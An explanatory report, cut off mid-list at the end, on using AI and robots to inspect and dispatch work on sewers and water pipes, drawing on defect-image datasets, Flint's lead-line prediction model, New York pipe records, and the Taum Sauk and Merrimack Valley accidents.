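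Japan then ordered inspections of about 5,000 kilometres of sewers that were at least 2 metres wide and more than 30 years old. By the end of February 2026, utilities had inspected 4,692 kilometres and found that 748 kilometres, about 16 percent, needed action, according to Jiji Press's *748 km of Japan’s Sewers Classified as Requiring Action* (2026).

The government had tightened the grading, so earlier inspectors had not necessarily missed problems in all 748 kilometres. One finding of the most severe damage now puts a pipe in the most urgent category, instead of two, according to Shiga Prefecture's *下水道管路の全国特別重点調査の概要*. The government also gave priority to sewers leading to treatment works or pumping stations where grit had increased markedly.

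### Teaching software to recognise defects

Software that examines camera footage learns from images that people have labelled. Haurum and Moeslund's *Sewer-ML* (2021) provided researchers with a shared collection of 1.3 million images from three Danish utilities, in which licensed inspectors had labelled 17 types of defect, according to Aalborg University. The best model at the time scored 55 percent on defects and 91 percent on normal pipes.

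Neither score is the share of images that the model got right. The defect score is based on a formula that combines two measures:

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

P is the share of reported defects that are real, and R is the share of real defects that the model finds. R affects the score more. For a single type of defect, a model that finds 70 percent of the defects but is right in only 30 percent of its reports scores about 55 percent, as does one that finds 50 percent and is right in 90 percent of its reports. The first model would send many more robots to pipes without defects, so a utility can't base its dispatch decisions on this score alone.

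More training images do not always improve a model. *Sewer-ML* contains many poor images, and a later study, *Dataset Optimisation for Enhanced Automated Sewer Damage Detection*, got better results by training on a carefully selected 3 percent or less of the collection. The labels can also be wrong. If a model finds a crack that the inspector missed, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

The United Kingdom now has a smaller collection that engineers checked more closely. WRc, a water consultancy, took footage from seven water companies in which inspectors had already recorded the defects. It extracted 726,290 images, then checked and sorted them to produce a free library of about 27,000, according to WRc's *A global first in sewer inspection launches*. The library covers 72 types of defect. At least four water companies use it through their AI suppliers, according to the Ofwat Innovation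 Fund, which paid for the project.

WRc wanted 1,000 images of each type, the number that software suppliers considered ideal for training, but reached this target for only 17 of the 72 types. A few other types of defect are missing because the team could not find any usable images.

*A Deep Learning Benchmark Analysis of the Publicly Available WRc Dataset* (George, Shepherd and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard image-recognition networks on the library. It combined the 72 types into 31 broader classes and kept the 13 with at least 800 images. The networks classified 62 to 67 percent of the test images correctly.

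Some of the networks' mistakes would matter more than others. The networks often confused cracks with fractures, which are cracks that have opened up. They also confused ordinary pipe connections with defective ones. A dispatch system that made this mistake could send a crew to a sound pipe or fail to send one to a damaged pipe. Merging the classes that looked most alike raised accuracy to between 72 and 77 percent, but removed these distinctions.

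The correct class was among a network's top three predictions for 87 to 90 percent of the images. A reviewer could use such a shortlist to get through footage faster, but a dispatch system would have to account for all three possibilities or act on the top prediction, which would be wrong about a third of the time.

Performance in a real sewer could be better or worse. The three networks are small by current standards, and newer models may well do better. But every image in the library shows a recorded feature, so the test did not measure how often a network would report a defect in a clean stretch of pipe. George and colleagues also duplicated some images in two classes to reach 1,000, apparently before separating the training and test images. If so, some test images may also have been in the training set.

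None of this shows whether software is better than an inspector. An inspector has to notice a defect in moving footage and choose from a long list of codes, while the networks were given a clear image of a defect and chose from 13 classes. A fair comparison would give both the same unedited footage of pipes whose condition had been checked independently, for example by digging them up.

### Why rare defects are the hardest

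The Ofwat Innovation Fund's *Rethinking wastewater systems* describes the missing types of defect as "a low risk gap as they are rare instances". Rarity makes the risk low only if missing a rare defect costs no more than missing a common one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every 1,000 defects are cracks that cost £1,000 each if missed, and one is an imminent collapse that would cost £1 million. Missing the collapse would cost five times as much as missing all 200 cracks. The collapse of the Potomac Interceptor, a large sewer near Washington, in January 2026 was a rare event of this kind.

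Software also learns to recognize rare defects less well than common ones. Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, so a defect that appears in one image in a thousand has little influence. A network that never reported this defect would still be correct about its presence or absence in 99.9 percent of the images. Engineers can give rare types more weight during training, but with only a handful of examples, a network can't learn much about how a defect varies.

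Testing is just as difficult. The library has fewer than ten images of exfiltration, which is sewage leaking out through the pipe wall. If it had five and a network detected all of them, the network's true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 55 percent, and using all five for testing would leave none for training. George and colleagues left out the 18 classes with the fewest images, so their accuracy figures do not cover the rarest defects.

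### Flint: a model that chose where to dig

Models that rank pipes by risk are easier to check if crews later dig up the pipes. Crews dug up many pipes in Flint, Michigan, where the city was looking for lead in its service lines, the small pipes that connect homes to the water main. Flint had switched its supply to the local river in April 2014 without the treatment needed to prevent corrosion, and lead from the pipes had contaminated the drinking water.

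The city's records, on old maps and more than 100,000 index cards, were unreliable. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) reported in *ActiveRemediation* that about a quarter of the 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines had another material in at least part of the line. They built a model to estimate each home's chance of having a hazardous line, meaning one with lead or galvanised steel. The home's age, value and location were the most useful information.

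At first, crews had mostly dug at homes where they expected to find lead, so the model's data did not represent the whole city. The researchers therefore chose a broader sample of homes for inspection by hydrovac, a truck that uses a water jet and suction to dig a small hole, and fed the results back into the model. Each inspection cost as little as $250, compared with $2,500 for fully excavating a line that turned out to be safe.

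Abernethy and colleagues tested the model on 1,606 homes that they had kept out of its training data, and it was right about 91.6 percent of them. Their paper is inconsistent about the rates of false positives and false negatives. It first states that the model found 97 percent of hazardous lines, but later gives a false-negative rate of 27 percent, which would mean it found only 73 percent.

The later passage appears to have swapped the two error rates, judging by the other figures. The researchers classified the 81 percent of homes with the highest scores as hazardous. That share is consistent with the overall accuracy if the model missed 3 percent of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27 percent of safe ones, but not if the rates are reversed.

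These rates imply that about 78 percent of the test homes had hazardous lines, far more than in the city as a whole. EGLE's *ICYMI* (2026), an announcement from Michigan's environment department, reports that by July 2026, when Flint removed its last known lead line, crews had replaced lines at about 36 percent of the properties they had excavated. If 36 percent of homes had hazardous lines and the error rates stayed the same, the share of flagged homes that actually had one would fall from about 93 percent to 67 percent.

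The city's results changed sharply after the engineering company AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model's predictions. The annual figures come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of an article in The Atlantic, and the totals come from EGLE:

| Period | Properties dug | Lines replaced | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
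| 2018, to mid-December | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |
| Whole programme, to July 2026 | almost 32,000 | about 11,600 | about 36% |

The lower share made each replacement much more expensive. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) puts the cost of replacing a line at $5,000 and digging up a safe one at $3,000. Including the needless digs, each replacement costs about $6,300 at a 70 percent success rate and $22,000 at 15 percent.

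But the mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted crews to work in every part of the city and to dig at every house on the blocks they chose, so AECOM was not trying to beat the model at predicting where the lead was. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46 of them. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, they dug at only 163 homes and found it at 156. The fall in the success rate therefore reflects the decision to dig almost everywhere, and does not show how well engineers could have chosen homes if they had been asked to find lead as quickly as possible.

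In 2016, before the model guided the work, people picked homes using water tests and the presence of vulnerable residents, such as young children. Of the first 171 excavations in the main programme, 165 found lead in the public part of the line. These homes were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods with a lot of lead, so this success rate would probably not have lasted. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledged that their model had less influence on which homes received replacements than on which received hydrovac inspections. The 2017 results therefore can't be attributed entirely to the model.

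Their estimate that the model could reduce needless replacement visits from 18.8 percent to 2 percent is also less certain than it looks, because it came from a simulation using homes that the city had already examined. Many were in the programme because someone expected to find lead there.

Weaver had reason to dig everywhere, because the success rate reflects needless digs but not the lead pipes left in the ground. If the model missed 3 percent of Flint's roughly 11,600 hazardous lines, a city that dug only where the model predicted lead would leave about 350 of them behind. Cheaper inspections could miss lead too. In 2018, crews found lead in lines that had looked like copper through the small hydrovac holes, and Weaver ordered full excavations instead. But people who probably had lead pipes waited longer while crews dug up copper elsewhere.

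A 2019 legal settlement resolved much of this conflict by changing the order of the work. The city had to start with up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have hazardous lines, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. NRDC, an environmental group, was one of the organisations that had sued the city. Flint planned to dig at the remaining homes afterwards, so a low ranking would delay a dig but not prevent it.

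The model's developers say in MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* that the success rate returned to about 70 percent. This is good evidence that the model could direct crews to lead pipes, even though the city had changed its priorities at the same time.

The model was better at ranking neighbourhoods than at estimating the chance of finding lead. In the five voting precincts where crews dug most in 2018, its predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines among 1,565 excavations, according to figures from Webb and colleagues. Crews found about 130. The model had correctly identified most of these precincts as poor places to look, but its probabilities were more than twice as high as they should have been. This error matters little if a city only needs to know where to dig first, but it matters a lot if a dispatch system multiplies the probability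 by the cost of a failure.

Another model of Flint's pipes did worse at first. Sohail (2026), in *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification*, describes how the researcher Goovaerts checked a 2017 model against 26,750 excavations. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the model scored 0.9 for copper and galvanised pipes but only 0.6 for lead, the material the city most needed to find. A different statistical method raised the lead score to 0.8.

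### New York: lines that nobody digs up

Flint eventually dug up most of its lines, including many that the model had rated safe. In New York State, utilities can classify a line using a statistical model, and in most cases no crew checks the result. Sohail examined the public records of all 153 localities that had classified at least 100 addresses this way. Of these localities, 75 had recorded a single material for all of those addresses.

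That may be correct where all the housing is new. But in seven localities, the utility's own crews had found lead in at least 1 percent of the lines they checked. In the village of East Rochester, a model classified 472 lines, and the records list all of them as free of lead. Crews dug up 557 other lines there and found lead in 9.7 percent.

Five of the seven localities are the boroughs of New York City, which used a model to record 43,215 addresses as free of lead. These homes are newer than most in the city, so they should have fewer lead lines. Sohail allowed for the age of the buildings and still estimated that about 1,150 to 1,450 of the addresses, or roughly 3 percent, have a lead line.

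The records don't show what the model originally predicted. It may have made wrong predictions with high confidence, or the city may have sent crews to all the doubtful addresses and recorded the model's result only for the rest. The software that prepared the records may also have removed any sign of uncertainty. Sohail therefore does not give an error rate for the model.

New York's guidance calls for random physical checks and lets the state change the number required as the results come in. But the typical locality had physically checked only about one line for every seven it had classified with a model, and 23 of the 153 localities had checked none.

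## What goes wrong when the system decides and nobody checks?

A wrong entry in New York's pipe records does harm only when someone relies on it. A dispatch system would rely on such entries every day. If nobody approved its decisions, a flood might be the first sign of a mistake.

A person can prevent some of these mistakes, but usually only with information the software lacks. An operator who looks at the same false reading will probably draw the same wrong conclusion. Since no utility appears to let software dispatch robots by itself, the best evidence comes from accidents in other automatic systems. U.S. federal investigators have described two such accidents in detail.

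### Taum Sauk: sensors that read too low

If a level sensor reads too low, a dispatch system can miss a blockage. The same kind of error led to the collapse of a reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, in December 2005.

The electricity company AmerenUE pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir and let it run back down through turbines when it needed power. The reservoir covered 55 acres and could hold 1.5 billion gallons, according to USGS's *Peak Discharge, Flood Profile, Flood Inundation, and Debris Movement* (2006). It had no spillway to carry away excess water, so the company had to stop the pumps before the reservoir overflowed. Operators at another plant controlled the pumps remotely.

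The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission appointed three engineers to investigate. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain that AmerenUE had lined the reservoir in 2004 and replaced its level sensors. The new sensors hung in plastic pipes near the bottom and measured the water pressure, which a controller used to calculate the level. To avoid making holes in the liner, the installers attached the pipes to cables instead of anchoring them to the concrete. The pipes came loose, probably because of the current from the pumps. As they bent, they pulled the sensors up to where the pressure was lower, so the calculated level was too low.

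People noticed the problem almost three months before the collapse. On 25 September 2005, as the remnants of Hurricane Rita passed, workers saw water pouring over the wall. Two days later there were no waves, but the plant superintendent saw that the water was still within four inches of the top. A colleague stopped using the one sensor of three that disagreed with the others, and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

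In early October the staff saw that the pipes had bent and understood that this lowered the readings. They reduced the automatic shut-off level by two feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as one of them wrote. By late November they had the materials for a repair but were having trouble scheduling a diver.

The two-foot margin was too small. On the morning of 13 December, a pressure gauge in the power station showed the water 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. That night, the displayed level stayed flat for about 12 minutes while both pumps were running, although the water should have risen by about two feet. Water was already flowing over the wall when an operator stopped the last pump by hand at 5.15 the next morning, just before the automatic shut-off would have done so.

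Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when the water touched them. However, both were higher than the lowest part of the wall:

| Level | Elevation (feet) |
|---|---|
| Last reading before the pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic shut-off for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | about 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | about 1,597.7 |
| Highest level the water probably reached | 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 |

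Originally, either probe could stop the pumps. A contractor later changed the controller so that both had to stay wet for a minute, and an internal email suggests that staff had also chosen the probes' height to prevent waves from stopping the pumps unnecessarily. The attempt to avoid false alarms left the reservoir without a working backup. A utility faces the same trade-off between needless and missed dispatches.

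The water washed away the rock embankment beneath the wall and opened a gap about 720 feet wide, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. The flood swept through a state park and injured a family, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*.

An operator made the final decision to stop the pump, but relied on the same false reading as the controller. Looking at the water would have revealed the error, but Hendron and colleagues found that there were almost no visual checks. The staff who had looked in September understood much of the problem but kept the reservoir in use.

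Only one of the operators the panel interviewed remembered seeing the display freeze. Software could have detected the fault with two simple tests. It could have compared the reservoir sensors with the gauge in the power station whenever the water was still, and raised an alarm if the level didn't rise while the pumps were running. A dispatch system could use similar tests, such as checking that the level in a wet well falls when its pumps start.

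Slow drift is harder to detect if the software keeps updating the level it treats as normal. Suppose that fat raises the level in a sewer by 1 millimetre a day, and the software compares each reading with the average of the previous 30 days. The reading will never exceed that average by more than about 16 millimetres, so an alarm set at 50 millimetres will not go off even after the level has risen by 200 millimetres. A sensor drifting downwards at the same speed could hide the rise completely. A worker who lifted the manhole cover would probably see the fat, but someone who only glanced at each day's graph could miss it too. Comparing the readings with a fixed reference, such as the level just after the last cleaning, would help reveal a gradual rise, but someone would have to check the sensor to find out whether it had drifted.

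### Merrimack Valley: two regulators and one abandoned main

A second sensor offers little protection if the same event can disable both, as happened with the pressure regulators on a gas network in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, on 13 September 2018.

The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), describes a network that supplied homes with gas at about 0.5 pounds per square inch. Fourteen stations reduced the gas to that pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch. Each station had two regulators in series, the second as a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the main, and if the pressure in the line fell, the regulator opened to let in more gas.

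Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew cut off the old main, as instructed. But the pressure-sensing lines of a regulator station about half a mile away were still attached to it. As the pressure in the old main fell, the station's two regulators opened fully and fed high-pressure gas into the live mains. An hour and twenty minutes later, an employee measured 2.5 pounds per square inch in a nearby home, about five times the normal pressure.

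The resulting fires and explosions killed an 18-year-old man, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. Tests showed that the regulators had worked as designed. The NTSB called the accident a common mode failure, meaning that one event defeated both the main protection and its backup.

People were also watching the network. The first high-pressure alarm reached a control centre in Ohio at 4.04 p.m., and the controller phoned a technician two minutes later. At 4.30 p.m. a technician at the station heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off. A human on the loop has to be able to stop the system, but these controllers could not operate the gas network remotely.

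Better planning could also have prevented the accident. In 2016 the construction leader emailed the department that maintained the regulators to say that the crew would eventually move the sensing lines. The leader still signed reviews of a plan that omitted this step, and the department took no part in those reviews. The company partly blamed a long project delay, during which most of the staff changed, but the NTSB concluded that the delay made no difference because the original plan already omitted the step.

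The company and the industry already knew about the danger. A 2015 company notice had warned that loss of flow through a sensing line could be catastrophic, but it required precautions only for digging within 25 feet of a station. A nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. Several trained people still missed a problem that others had already described, so it is hard to argue that one more approval would have been enough.

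Shared causes can greatly increase the risk that two sensors fail together. Suppose each sensor is down 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both will be down 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut or a faulty software update, both will be down about 0.11 percent of the time, or eleven times as often. A utility would therefore gain more from a second sensor that works differently and has its own power supply than from another copy of the first.

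### What carries over to a dispatch system

Neither accident involved AI. The controller at Taum Sauk followed fixed rules, and the Merrimack Valley regulators responded to the pressure in a pipe. Both accidents are still relevant to AI because the equipment responded correctly to a reading that no longer described the water or gas it was controlling. A more sophisticated decision rule using the same reading would have failed too. Software that compared many readings might have detected the discrepancy, but only if its designers had included an independent source of information.

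The comparison is weaker for consequences. The pumps and regulators acted directly on a hazard, and a mistake at the regulators became dangerous within minutes. A wrong dispatch decision usually sends a robot to a clear pipe or leaves a damaged pipe as it was. People then have more time to correct the mistake, but they may also take much longer to discover it.

Stopping is also less useful as a precaution with a dispatch system, because it can leave a blocked sewer to flood. At Taum Sauk, stopping the pumps would have put the plant in a safe state, a condition a machine can return to without causing harm. Neither accident shows what happens when the readings are right but the policy is wrong, as with the Breda agent that never chose maintenance.

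### A record storm

A model's estimates can become unreliable in conditions that were absent from its training data. The invented level sensor from the single-alarm example raised false alarms on 5 percent of clear days. Suppose that a record storm increases this to 50 percent, and that a utility has 12,000 such sensors, about as many as South West Water. With 0.5 percent of its sewers blocked, it would have these alarms:

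| | Ordinary day | Record storm |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 54 | 54 |
| False alarms | 597 | 5,970 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Expected benefit of sending a robot | £1,327 | £143 |

Sending a robot costs £800 on average, so during the storm an alarm alone no longer justifies sending one. But if the software still used the ordinary false-alarm rate, it would calculate an expected benefit of £1,327 per alarm and try to dispatch more than 6,000 robots.

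An engineer would know about the storm and might tell the crews to wait. Waiting would avoid thousands of needless trips, but the engineer could not pick out the 54 real alarms by looking at them one at a time. Checking which manholes stay full after their neighbours have drained would work better. Software could make that comparison faster than a person, if someone had programmed it to.

The utility could also program the system to hand control to people whenever rainfall exceeds anything in its training data, but they would then receive thousands of decisions at once, probably on their busiest night of the year.

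### Too many good decisions at once

Even if the software estimates every probability correctly, the utility can run out of robots. Suppose 300 alarms each justify a trip, but the utility has only 100 robots. If the robots go out in the order in which the alarms arrive, a sewer beside a hospital may wait behind a hundred less serious cases.

To avoid this, the software would need to consider all the alarms together and keep some robots in reserve. How many it should keep depends on what might happen in the next few hours. A duty manager who has heard that a pumping station is about to lose power may judge this better than software that receives only sewage levels.

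People can run out of resources just as quickly. In the Merrimack Valley, the three local fire departments took less than 30 minutes to use up their lists of neighbouring departments to call for help. A state plan eventually brought in more than 180 fire departments. A utility could make a similar agreement to borrow crews, but a regional storm might leave its neighbours with none to spare.

### A harm that nobody counted

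A dispatch system minimises only the costs that people have given it. In the single-alarm example, the flood would cost £20,000. Suppose another sewer overflows into a river instead of a house, and the software counts only the £2,000 cleanup cost. After an alarm, the expected benefit of sending the robot is £133, so the robot stays in the depot. If the harm to the river is valued at £30,000, including it raises the expected benefit to about £2,100, and the robot should go.

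The software would repeat this mistake at every similar sewer, however often the river became polluted. A person might notice dead fish or get an angry phone call and send crews, even if they couldn't put a price on the river. But people often leave out harms too, especially when the benefits are easier to measure.

The Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* reports that every extra foot of water at Taum Sauk meant more electricity to sell, and that employees described a practice of filling the reservoir as high as possible. The superintendent told investigators about feeling pressure from the company after lowering the level slightly in October 2005. Flint's switch to river water was also meant to save money, and Abernethy and colleagues describe how officials overlooked the difference in the water's chemistry.

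Some harms are easy to overlook because they fall on someone else's network. In East Boston in 1983, a broken water main flooded an underground gas regulator and held its valve open, which more than doubled the gas pressure. The fires and an explosion destroyed a restaurant and two homes, according to the NTSB. A water utility that counted only its own repairs and its customers' claims would underestimate the cost of such a burst. Its staff might also underestimate it if they didn't know a gas regulator was nearby.

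### Separate agents that conflict

Separate agents can each make a sensible choice and still produce a bad result. Suppose a pumping station has two worn pumps, either of which can handle the flow alone. Each has a 20 percent chance of failing this month, and the failures are independent. Servicing a pump costs £1,500 and eliminates that chance. Losing both pumps would cause £100,000 of damage.

| Pumps serviced | Service cost | Expected damage | Total |
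|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| One | £1,500 | £0 | £1,500 |
| Both | £3,000 | £0 | £3,000 |

The best choice is to service exactly one pump. But if two identical agents receive the same information and follow the same fixed rule, they will make the same choice and service both pumps or neither. A rule as simple as "service the older pump first" would solve this.

Larger systems are harder to coordinate, partly because each agent is learning while the others change their behaviour. In the four-component systems that Bhustali and colleagues simulated, the choice of learning method made a large difference. When the system needed only one working component, using separate agents added an average of 10.3 percent to costs, but only 6.3 percent with the best method. A utility could therefore lose a lot of money by choosing the wrong method, even if each agent appeared to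 work well in its own tests.

Agents can also interfere with each other's work. One might take a water main out of service for an inspection on the same night that another closes the only alternative route. A manager with both work orders would probably notice the conflict, but two managers in different departments might not. In the Merrimack Valley, the engineers planned the new main while another department looked after the regulators, and nobody checked that the plan covered the sensing lines between them.

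### How inspections can hide defects

A dispatch system can also become more certain of a mistake as it collects more data. This happens in a loop:

1. The software predicts that one district has more defects than another.
2. The utility sends its robots to that district.
3. The robots find defects there and learn nothing about the other district.
4. The software adds these findings to its records and becomes more confident in its first prediction.

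Suppose that a utility has two districts, North and South, with 1,000 pipes each. In North 10 percent of the pipes are defective, and in South 20 percent are. Crews have so far inspected 60 pipes in North and found 6 defects, but they have inspected only 10 pipes in South and found 2. Each year the software sends all 100 available inspections to the district with more recorded defects. On average, the records develop like this:

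| | Defects recorded in North | Defects recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| After 1 year | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| After 2 years | 26 | 2 | 93% |
| After 5 years | 56 | 2 | 97% |

South has twice as many defective pipes, but the records make it look almost free of defects. An engineer who knew that South had older pipes might question this, but someone who saw only the records would find five years of data that seem to confirm it.

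Dividing the number of defects by the number of inspections solves part of the problem. The original records would then correctly show defect rates of 10 percent in North and 20 percent in South. But a small sample can still mislead. The first ten inspections in South had an 11 percent chance of finding no defects. If that had happened, the software would have estimated a rate of zero, sent every robot to North and never collected the evidence that could correct the estimate.

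*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that decides where to send police. In the paper's model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of recorded crime, and any crime the officer finds adds to the record.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the software never reliably learns this. The share of visits each area gets settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, almost all visits eventually go to the area with the 11 percent rate.

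A utility that only wants to find as many defects as possible can reasonably choose an 11 percent district over a 10 percent one every time. But it may then mistake the records for a complete account of where its defects are and conclude that the 10 percent district needs no money for repairs.

Reports from the public weaken the loop because they also come from places that nobody has inspected. Suppose the defect rates are 5 and 15 percent, so the first district has a quarter of the defects, and reports match these rates. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the first district would receive 18 percent of the visits if reports and discoveries counted equally, but only 5 percent if discoveries counted nine times as much. Customers notice a blocked drain but not a crack in a buried sewer, so their reports would do little to correct a model of structural defects.

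The usual way to choose inspections can make the problem worse. The value-of-information method favours inspections that are likely to change the next decision, so it skips many that would teach the model something but leave that decision the same. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), a study of structural monitoring, explains that this risk-based approach is more prone to biased samples than choosing inspections only for how much they teach the model.

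### The price of random inspections

The remedy is to inspect some pipes at random, whatever the software predicts. In the example, the utility could reserve 20 of its 100 annual inspections for randomly chosen pipes in South. At £800 each, these would take £16,000 of the inspection budget.

The loss from random inspections depends on what the robots would have found elsewhere. In North, 20 inspections would find two defects on average. If only 2 percent of South's pipes were defective, 20 random inspections there would find 0.4 on average, so the utility would find 1.6 fewer defects a year. If 20 percent were defective, they would find four, and the utility could then move its other inspections to South and find about 20 defects a year instead of 10.

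Twenty inspections can distinguish these two cases fairly well. The chance of finding at least two defects is 93 percent if one in five of South's pipes is defective, but only 6 percent if one in fifty is. Distinguishing a defect rate of 10 percent from one of 11 percent would take thousands of inspections and would rarely be worth the money.

Flint shows how far an unrepresentative sample can mislead people. Crews found lead at almost every home in the first digs, although city records had suggested it at only 40 percent of them. Partly from these results, Abernethy and colleagues estimated in November 2016 that the city needed to replace between 20,600 and 37,100 lines, roughly two to three times as many as it eventually did. Empty homes may explain some of the difference, and the choice of homes for the first digs may also have contributed, since crews had started where they expected lead.

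The researchers also calculated how hydrovac inspections before excavation would affect the cost of replacing lines at 1,000 homes, of which 77 percent had hazardous lines:

| Homes inspected before excavation | Average cost per line replaced |
|---|---|
| None | $5,747 |
| 10 percent, chosen at random | $5,705 |
| All | $5,325 |

Random inspections saved money here even before anyone used the results to improve the model, because an inspection cost a tenth as much as the needless excavation it could prevent. A utility would not see the same immediate saving from inspecting sewers it had no plans to dig up.

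Even a random sample can miss pipes that are hard to reach. The hydrovac trucks could not dig through driveways or pavements, so 20 to 25 percent of attempts failed. Robots would likewise be unable to enter pipes that are too narrow or too full, so a utility would need another way to check some of them.

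## What goes wrong once the robot is inside the pipe?

A robot may jam, run out of power or wash away, and the people above ground may not find out, because radio often fades within a few metres in a buried pipe. So they have to decide beforehand what the robot should do when something goes wrong. This is difficult in a sewer, because even a robot that simply stops can cause a flood.

### Why radio fades underground

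Soil blocks wifi, Bluetooth and mobile phone signals, and water blocks them even more, according to an article in The Conversation. An empty sewer can carry radio waves along its length, as a tunnel does, but usually not far.

In *Measurement of Wireless LAN Characteristics in Sewer Pipes for Sewer Inspection Systems* (2016), Nagashima, Tanaka and Ishihara tested ordinary wireless equipment in a buried plastic pipe 20 centimetres wide and 8 metres long, with 4 centimetres of water in it. The signal reached 3 metres at 920 megahertz and 2.4 gigahertz, and the far end of the pipe at 5 gigahertz.

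The lowest frequency did not travel furthest, although the researchers had expected it to, as it would in open air. A radio signal needs clear space around the straight line between transmitter and receiver, and lower frequencies need more of it. In a narrow pipe, soil and water take up much of that space. The range was also shorter when the devices floated on the water than when they sat in the middle of the pipe.

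Doychinov and Robertson (2022) found similar results in a concrete sewer pipe. In *Radio Wave Propagation Inside Buried Sewer Pipes for Infrastructure Robotics*, they measured how much radio power was lost over 2.83 metres of clean, empty pipe buried in dry sand. The loss was 73.7 decibels at 2.45 gigahertz and 42.4 decibels at 5.8 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the power to a tenth, so about one part in 23 million remained at 2.45 gigahertz.

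Manholes are at least 100 metres apart, according to Doychinov and Robertson. They calculated that at 5.8 gigahertz even the part of the signal that fades most slowly loses 3.4 decibels per metre, or about 340 decibels over 100 metres. The wifi equipment that Nagashima and colleagues used could tolerate a loss of only a little over 100 decibels. The loss would probably be greater in a working sewer, because it contains sewage and its walls are dirty.

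According to *Smart Navigation for In-pipe Robots with Multi-phase Motion Control and Particle Filter* (2021), metal pipes stop all radio signals from reaching the surface, while low-frequency signals can pass through the wall of a non-metal pipe. Gas mains contain no water to block the signal, but NYSEARCH's *Explorer Wireless Range Extender* still calls wireless range the last known barrier to long-range robots in them.

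Light and sound are the main alternatives. The figures below for light and sound come from The Conversation and Pipebots (2019), and those for radio come from Nagashima and colleagues:

| Method | Reach in a pipe | Data rate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 3 to over 8 metres | About 19 megabits per second at 8 metres | Soil, water and metal |
| Light | Up to tens of metres in water | Potentially gigabits per second | Bends and murky water |
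| Sound | Miles | A few bits per second | Too slow for pictures |

Relays could extend the range. Pipebots proposed robots whose only job would be to pass on messages, and See, Abd-Alhameed and colleagues developed an antenna that fits inside a manhole and connects to the mobile phone network. But a signal with a range of 8 metres would need about a dozen relays for every 100 metres of sewer, and any of them could come loose or catch debris.

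### Deciding before the robot goes in

A cable avoids the radio problem but limits how far the robot can travel. Without a cable, a person can approve the trip but usually can't watch or stop a robot that is 50 metres from the nearest manhole.

Sound could still carry a simple order. At 5 bits per second, an eight-bit command to come back would take less than two seconds to send. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take almost two days, so the operator would have to give the order without seeing what was in front of the robot.

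Wireless contact could be much better at the manholes. Nagashima and colleagues calculated that a camera drifting at 1 metre per second could send 43 megabytes while passing a wireless receiver, and that 100 metres of modest-quality video would take up only about 25 megabytes. This would suit inspection, but an operator would see each problem only after the camera had passed it.

Before the robot enters, the utility therefore has to specify which pipes it may use, whether it may push against an obstacle, how much battery it must keep in reserve, and what it should do if it loses contact. A system that dispatches robots automatically would have to set these rules for every trip, or apply rules that people had set for each type of pipe.

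### When stopping causes a flood

A robot that stops in a sewer is an obstruction, and wipes and other debris can collect around it. Stopping is therefore less safe for it than for many other machines, like the pumps at Taum Sauk, which can reach a safe state by stopping. Nagashima and colleagues wanted their drifting sensors to be small and light partly so that they would not clog the pipe.

Suppose a robot and the debris around it completely block a sewer 22.5 centimetres wide carrying 2 litres of sewage per second. The 100 metres of pipe upstream can hold about 4,000 litres, so it would fill in about half an hour, or sooner if it was already partly full. The sewage would then rise in the manhole. A crew that took an hour to arrive might be too late, even if the robot had reported that it was stuck.

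After a fault, the robot could let the flow carry it to the next manhole, but it might jam on the way or miss the exit. It could also drive back to where it started, if it still has power and nothing has fallen into the pipe behind it. The best choice depends on the fault, so designers have to plan for several.

### MAKRO's way out

The German robot MAKRO was an early attempt at autonomous sewer inspection. *Dynamic replanning in uncertain environments for a sewer inspection robot* (Adria, Streich and Hertzberg, 2004) describes its planning software. MAKRO was 2 metres long, weighed 50 kilograms and had six jointed segments. It couldn't turn round inside a pipe, so it had an identical head at each end and could drive equally well in both directions.

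An operator chose the starting manhole, the inspection tasks and the exit on a map, and MAKRO then worked alone. In tests in the town of Siegburg, its wireless link reached only 2 metres into the pipe, which was enough to start a mission and to recover the robot at the end.

The software divided problems into three kinds:

- **Blockage:** something is in the way.
- **Danger:** the robot is in a position where it could damage itself and become immobile.
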